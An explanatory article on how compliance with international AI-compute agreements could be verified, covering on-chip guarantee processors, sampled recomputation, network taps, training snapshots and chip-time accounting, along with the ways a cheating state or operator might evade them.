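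The absolute speed required matters more than that correction. Blackwell Ultra performs up to 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1/192 of that is 26 trillion. Petrie and Aarne suggest building on open-source security chips such as OpenTitan, which mainly handle keys and signatures. Such a chip would need a large block of extra arithmetic circuits to reach 26 trillion operations per second.

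Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, for example, produces about 67 million entries. In the time the accelerator takes to compute them, a guarantee processor with 1/192 of its computing power could recheck about 350,000. If 0.01 per cent of the entries are false, a random sample of that size contains about 35 false ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a quadrillion.

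If only one entry is false, the sample has a 1 in 192 chance of including it. But if the error recurs in every product, sampling 574 products gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and a Blackwell chip at full speed could compute that many in about an eighth of a second.

The 1/192 figure is not based on a detection target. If 0.01 per cent of results are false, catching at least one with 95 per cent probability takes about 30,000 checks, so a processor one twelfth as powerful would be enough. Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power could be workable.

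### Reading the data takes longer than checking it

To recompute one entry of the product, the guarantee processor must read a row and a column of 8,192 numbers each. It then performs 8,192 multiplications and 8,191 additions, or about one operation per number read.

Blackwell Ultra finishes the whole product in about 0.22 milliseconds at its top speed for 8-bit numbers. If the guarantee processor fetched the data separately for each of the 350,000 entries it checks, it would have to read 5.7 gigabytes in that time, or 26 terabytes per second. The accelerator's own memory supplies only 8 terabytes per second, so even a processor inside the memory stack could not check entries this way at the proposed rate.

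A processor on the network card would read the accelerator's memory far more slowly, because it would have to use PCIe, the standard link between components in a server. Petrie and Aarne give the speed of this link as 128 gigabytes per second for the older H100, but Nvidia's figures show that this is the total for both directions, so only half is available for reading. Blackwell chips have a newer version of PCIe that is twice as fast, so the processor could read at 128 gigabytes per second.

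In 0.22 milliseconds, that link can deliver 28 megabytes, enough to check about 1,700 entries instead of 350,000. If 0.01 per cent of the entries in one product are false, the chance of detecting an error falls from near certainty to 16 per cent. If only one entry is false, the chance falls to one in 39,000. The processor would use only about 1/200 of its planned computing power, because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. The link also carries the accelerator's ordinary network traffic, which would leave even less capacity for checking.

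This is still enough to catch a provider that runs a different model, but it seriously limits the detection of errors that affect at most one entry in 10,000.

The guarantee processor could read less data by storing each row and column for reuse. A sample of 350,000 random entries uses each row and column about 43 times on average, so the processor would need to read both matrices only once, a total of 134 megabytes. Reading them over the PCIe link takes about 1.05 milliseconds, nearly five times as long as the accelerator takes to compute the product. The guarantee processor could therefore check only about one product in five, and it would need enough fast memory to hold both matrices.

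If the small processor also read the finished matrix product, it could run a Freivalds check on about one product in seven. The check would cover every entry of the chosen products, but it would miss errors small enough to fall within the tolerance.

### Checking tiles instead of single entries

Entries in the same tile share rows and columns. Recomputing a t × t tile of the product of two n × n matrices requires reading t rows of the first matrix and t columns of the second, or 2tn numbers, and takes about 2t²n operations. The processor therefore performs about t operations for each number it reads.

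The table shows how much of the 8,192 × 8,192 product the guarantee processor could check while the accelerator computes it. It assumes 8-bit numbers, a 128-gigabyte link, and a guarantee processor that has 1/192 of Blackwell Ultra's computing power and reads the data for each tile separately.

| Piece checked | Operations per number read | Entries checked per product | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
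| Single entry | 1 | 1,700 | Link |
| 16 × 16 tile | 16 | 27,000 | Link |
| 128 × 128 tile | 128 | 220,000 | Link |
| 256 × 256 tile | 256 | 350,000 | Arithmetic |

With 256 × 256 tiles, the processor can use its full computing power and check about five of the product's 1,024 tiles, but all the entries it checks now lie in those five tiles. If the 6,700 or so false entries are scattered at random, this makes little difference, because the five tiles contain about 35 of them. If the false entries all lie within one tile, the processor finds them only if it picks that tile, which happens about once in 192 times. Checking 1,700 separate entries would find the same errors 16 per cent of the time, which is about 30 times as often, with a sample about 200 times smaller.

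Such clustering is realistic, because one faulty or sabotaged streaming multiprocessor could spoil whole tiles and leave the rest intact.

The processor can spread its checks more widely and keep most of the savings by picking 256 rows and 256 columns at random and recomputing every entry where they cross. This takes as much reading and arithmetic as one tile. If the false entries form an 82 × 82 block, the grid includes at least one of them about 86 per cent of the time. If the errors instead fill most of a single row, the grid usually misses them, because it includes any particular row only one time in 32. Scattered columns can also be slow to read, since memory delivers neighbouring numbers together and software often stores a matrix row by row.

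### How an attacker could defeat the checks

These calculations assume that the guarantee processor reads what is really in the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne doubt that a network card can rely on this, because its read requests pass through several other components and a skilled attacker might return false data along the way.

A sabotaged accelerator could do this especially easily, because it handles requests for its own memory. A request for one row and one column reveals which entry the processor is about to check. The accelerator could then compute that entry correctly, in about 16,000 operations, and return the correct value even though its memory held a wrong one. A commitment would help here too, if the accelerator had to send a hash of each result before the guarantee processor read anything.

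A guarantee processor on the network card also has access to the data that accelerators send to one another, so an attacker who falsified memory reads would have to keep them consistent with that traffic. Petrie and Aarne leave open how difficult this would be, and whether moving the processor to the memory stack or the accelerator die would make the design much safer. Nvidia's security mode for its GPUs currently blocks memory reads by other companies' devices, so Nvidia might have to change that mode before a network card could do the checks.

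Accelerators constantly reuse their memory, so if the guarantee processor reads an operation's inputs too late, the next operation may already have overwritten them. Making the accelerator wait would prevent this but slow it down. An attacker who can predict a check might also put correct data in memory just before it happens.

The time available may be shorter than Petrie and Aarne assumed. They estimate that an accelerator performs about ten operations per second that must be declared, adding about 10 kilobytes per second to the log. At full speed, however, Blackwell Ultra could compute about 4,500 of the 8,192 × 8,192 products per second. At one kilobyte per declaration, each accelerator would add about 4.5 megabytes per second to the log.

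Some intermediate results never reach main memory. Each streaming multiprocessor in Blackwell Ultra has 256 kilobytes of its own memory for them, which Nvidia added partly to reduce main-memory traffic. If software combines several operations and stores only the last result, the guarantee processor has to recompute the whole chain. If the result also depends on something inside the chip that the guarantee processor cannot read, it may be unable to recompute the result.

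**Physical tampering.** The enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting up to 1,400 watts of heat escape from each Blackwell Ultra chip. It also complicates repairs. A larger enclosure is easier to design but more likely to contain a chip that fails, and opening it once gives an attacker access to many accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne think a national government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot say how much this would cost per device. An enclosure that only reveals tampering may be enough for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat secretly would have to open many of them without inspectors noticing. It would not stop a state that broke the treaty openly. For that case, Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that destroy the accelerator when someone breaks in, for instance by sending a high voltage through it.

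### Authenticating a random share of network traffic

Data arriving from another accelerator need a different check, because the receiver does not have the inputs that produced them. The sender's guarantee processor can attach an authentication tag, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. If anyone alters the data on the way, the tag no longer matches.

By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, encrypting and authenticating everything that an H100 exchanges with other GPUs over Nvidia's fastest link would take about 3 per cent of the H100's computing power. That is roughly six times what a processor with 1/192 of the chip's power could manage without special circuits. They therefore describe a cheaper scheme that authenticates only some blocks of data:

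1. The two guarantee processors privately share a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks will carry a real tag, on average about one in N.
3. The sender attaches a dummy tag to every other block, so that an attacker cannot tell which tags are real.
4. The receiver checks a random portion of the real tags.

Suppose that one block in 100 has a real tag and the receiver checks half of those. An attacker who alters one block then has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting caught, and one who alters 598 blocks has a 95 per cent chance. Like any random check, the scheme can easily miss a small number of alterations, so Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate the most important messages, such as those carrying the compute graph.

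The schedule has to stay secret. If the cryptographic circuits ran only when they made a real tag, their power use could reveal which blocks were safe to alter, so the circuits would have to run all the time. An attacker could also alter one block as a test and watch for a reaction, so the system should respond to a mismatch after an unpredictable delay. The scheme does not hide the data from eavesdroppers, and Petrie and Aarne warn that partial authentication makes the system's overall security much harder to assess.

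### The work required and the progress since

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| An enclosure that reveals tampering | 2–10 |
| The guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 |
| The compute graph and the checks on each operation | About 24 |
| Software that tests the graph against agreed rules | 4 for basic rules, at least 10 more for complex ones |

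Together these total about 50 to 90 person-years, or more if the complex rules prove difficult. Petrie and Aarne suggested a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing data centres, and hoped the system would be in large-scale use by 2027.

That date now looks unrealistic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classed the design among technologies that still need research and have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Ansari adds that the system fails if an attacker defeats the one guarantee processor, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all data through that processor would slow the accelerator.

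Some partial prototypes exist. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project to build a demonstration unit from ordinary components for less than $5,000, without trying to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype that measured an accelerator's power use in detail. Such measurements can suggest what type of work a chip is doing, but they cannot show whether an entry in a matrix product is correct.

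*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends the power-measurement approach with a program trained on recordings of the electric current drawn by GPUs. The program could tell AI training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for families of models it had not seen before. The experiments also covered operators who try to hide what they are doing, for example by running training in capacity left over from declared work. Recomputing declared results would miss that kind of cheating, so the two methods could complement each other.

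*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, also recommends adding a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to AI chips. It argues that relying on cryptographic proofs alone would take far too much computation for AI. The faster proof systems of November 2026 weaken that argument, but it still applies when a verifier needs to check everything a data centre does.

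If a guarantee processor serves two rival states, both must trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues think this trust is difficult to establish but could be achieved with transparent designs and supply chains. Their design for monitoring a data centre's outside connections doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own devices, and passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without processing it, let each side see what the other's devices send. The researchers plan to extend the method to the links between accelerators, where it could capture the data used in the computation.

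## Data-centre designs: re-running a sample of declared work

A small processor beside each accelerator has to keep pace with it, and rival states may never agree on who should make that processor. Several researchers have therefore proposed checking the work later, on machines outside the monitored servers. The operator declares what its chips did and keeps the records, and the verifier re-runs a random sample. These designs have mostly not been built, so most of their figures are estimates.

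### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit's 2023 design is meant to detect forbidden training runs. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights, which change with every training step. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (firmware) briefly pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights to the operator's storage and saves a hash of the copy. Over 30 days, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one snapshot.

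The operator also keeps a training record, which contains the training data in the order used, the settings and copies of the full weights at regular intervals. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must produce the matching snapshot and a training record that leads to it. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training on a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks, and tests whether the results agree within a tolerance.

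The snapshots link the record to the work the chips did. Without them, the operator could present the genuine record of a permitted run while its chips trained something else.

Shavit estimates that, with ten million chips in use, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

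Re-running does not expose every fake record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file disguised as training data. The code does the same when the verifier runs it, so every segment passes. An operator could also join the records of two unrelated runs. Only the join would be false, and a random sample would probably miss it, as it would any other single false result.

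The paper's remedies include testing every segment for sudden jumps in the weights, requiring a random order for the training data, and checking that the code computes gradients. Nobody has proved that such tests catch every fake. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, so that an operator must commit to a record without knowing all the tests it will face.

The snapshots also depend on firmware inside the accelerator. A state could collude with the chip's manufacturer to disable the firmware, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

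### Recording traffic and re-running jobs later

Cankaya's system overview, published in 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, does not rely on the accelerator to report on itself. The design works as follows:

1. Network taps on the cables between a group of servers and the outside world hash all the data that passes. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
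2. The operator keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which job. It also logs details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the batch size.
3. The verifier later picks a random subset of the hashes.
4. The operator sends the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters from different suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
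5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the job. If all the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The hashes serve as commitments, and the logged details should let different machines reproduce the original arithmetic exactly.

Re-running a large model in reasonable time takes fast chips, which a party may not be able to make itself. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted processor give the job to an untrusted accelerator. The processor passes on the declared inputs but withholds the declared output, so the accelerator cannot copy the operator's answer. Withholding the output would not help if the accelerator and the operator's chips contained the same Trojan.

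Cankaya and colleagues worked out the tap in more detail in a paper published at Oxford in April 2026. The tap hashes data in fixed-size groups, regardless of where one job ends and the next begins. In their example, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To satisfy a challenge to that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts, and the checking machines have to reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

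The team estimated the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second. A year of outgoing traffic would fill 1.26 billion gigabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is deliberately high, because it assumes that every token is sent with about 200 bytes of formatting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data for a month costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much as processing them.

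No comparable measurement exists for the whole system. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will depend on keeping the system's cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their tap, but expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Re-running 300 jobs

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips declares a million jobs a day, all about the same size. For 1 per cent of them, the operator diverts the chips to train a secret model and fills the records with answers from a much smaller model. The verifier picks 300 of the million jobs at random and re-runs them. The sample contains three false records on average, and the chance that it contains none is

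0.99^300 = 4.9 per cent.

The verifier therefore has a 95.1 per cent chance of detecting the diversion by re-running only 0.03 per cent of the day's work. If the diversion and the checks continue for a second day, the chance of escaping detection on both days is 0.24 per cent.

Diverting less each day would not help the operator much. If it diverts 0.01 per cent of the jobs, the verifier has only a 3 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, but a 95 per cent chance over 100 days. By then the operator has gained 1,000 chip-days, from ten chips over 100 days. Diverting 1 per cent gains the same amount in a single day. In general, an operator with C chips, facing s random checks a day, can divert about

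3C/s chip-days

before the chance of detection reaches 95 per cent. According to Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 3,640 H100-days at full speed. With 300 checks a day, an operator would divert that much unnoticed less than once in 50,000 attempts.

The hardware the verifier needs depends on how it re-runs the jobs. Each of the three clusters would need about 30 chips if they were as fast as the operator's. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that imitating the chips in software on ordinary processors would cost about 10,000 times as much. At that rate, re-running 0.03 per cent of the work would cost about three times as much as running the data centre.

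Cankaya suggests sampling smaller units, such as single passes through the model. If each job has 1,000 passes, re-running one pass from each of 300 jobs would cut the cost of imitation to about 0.3 per cent of the data centre's. The operator would also have to supply the intermediate results that each pass starts from.

As an alternative to the isolated room, Cankaya suggests that the operator prove cryptographically that it ran the sampled jobs as declared. With the proof system zkLLM, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of all requests broke the rules. Faster proof systems, such as FlashProve, would allow a larger sample for the same computing power.

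### Work that the operator never declared

If the operator trains a secret model on chips that it reports as idle, all 300 re-run jobs will match their records.

The taps make secret workloads harder to exploit, because their results have to leave the data centre in traffic that the operator must later explain. But Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the check allows for rounding differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of its declared answers by choosing between words that would both pass. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage. Even then, a secret workload could stay inside the data centre and send out only a few bits.

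The verifier therefore also has to account for the chips' time. The idea is that if the declared jobs were real and kept every chip busy, the chips had no time for anything else. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed the software achieves. The verifier compares the result with the total hours the chips were switched on.

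In one day, 100,000 H100s provide 2.4 million chip-hours. At Shavit's figure for peak speed, each chip can perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. Suppose the declared jobs add up to 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If utilisation was 50 per cent, they account for 2 million chip-hours, and a sixth of the data centre's time is unaccounted for. If utilisation was 41.7 per cent, they account for all of it. An honest operator with slower software would look the same as one hiding a sixth of its capacity.

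Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on workload and software. Even if the verifier could estimate total chip time to within 1 per cent, the operator could hide the equivalent of 1,000 chips. Over a month, that capacity would provide 30,000 chip-days, about what Shavit calculates for training Google's PaLM. Random checks on declared jobs would probably expose a diversion after 1,000 chip-days, so a careful cheat would leave the secret work undeclared rather than falsify a declared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

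Operators could also declare more work than they did, for example by listing the same job several times or submitting code with calculations they never performed. The verifier can look for duplicates, inspect the code, and require intermediate results that match its own when it re-runs the job.

Re-running could narrow the uncertainty about utilisation. Cankaya points out that the logs needed for exact recomputation also show how the operator grouped its requests and divided the model among its chips. The verifier could use these logs to simulate how busy each chip must have been, but this method is still only an outline. Power measurements give another estimate of the work done.

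The verifier could use a different test for chips that the operator reports as idle. It would fill their memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. If the chips answer in time, their memory has little room left for a secret model. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, and the verifier has to rule out help from other machines.

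Accounting for chip time covers only the data centres the verifier knows about. To find hidden ones, Shavit proposes a register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its final owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary quality. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes whistleblower programmes, because many people work on a large model. OpenAI, for example, named 287 contributors to GPT-4.

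### Whether catching a cheat once is enough

Cankaya's main argument for sampling is that a covert adversary fails if the verifier catches it even once, so a state that wants to appear compliant has to evade every layer of monitoring on every attempt. The designers themselves raise the main objections, the first of which concerns false alarms.

Suppose one honest job in 10,000 fails to match its record because of a hardware fault. At 300 checks a day, the verifier sees about 11 mismatches a year. Diverting 1 per cent of the jobs would add about three a day, which would be obvious. Diverting 0.01 per cent would raise the yearly total only from 11 to 22, and the operator could blame ageing hardware. Over the year, the operator would gain 3,650 chip-days, about as much computing as GPT-3 required. The earlier limit of 1,000 chip-days therefore holds only if the verifier can find out what caused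 the first mismatch.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of overconfidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes escalating in stages. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then sample the suspicious site more heavily, and later request more intrusive inspections or a temporary shutdown.

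Heavier sampling would help if the cheating continued. At 10,000 checks a day, faults alone would cause about 30 mismatches a month, and a 0.01 per cent diversion would raise that to about 60. But an operator who noticed the extra checks could stop cheating.

**Secrecy.** Hashes can reveal information about the messages they cover. If each hash covered a message with one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, and the rest of the message was predictable, the verifier could hash every possible message and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. The operator also has to store its customers' prompts, which may be confidential. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping them for only a few days or exempting small customers.

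The isolated room is a greater risk, because the verifier's machines handle the operator's weights and customer data there. Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could matter. The operator can compare everything that leaves the room with its own calculation and retransmit it through its own equipment, which removes signals hidden in the timing or the light. But a machine rigged to report a wrong result could still leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate, and a strict limit would cause more disputes over accidental faults.

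The re-runs need a location that both the operator and the verifier trust. A separate room in every data centre would keep the data on site but create more places where it could leak. A shared facility would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send their secrets there. Shavit concedes that maintaining a cluster both sides trust may be quite hard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier supply and guard the machines while the operator controls what leaves the building.

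Cankaya doubts that rivals can share a complex chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Each party in Cankaya's design therefore brings its own cluster. The drawback is that an operator whose job failed the check could program its cluster to report a pass. The clusters would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, but the disagreement would trigger an investigation. The third party's cluster could indicate which side was wrong, provided both sides had agreed on a third party they trusted.
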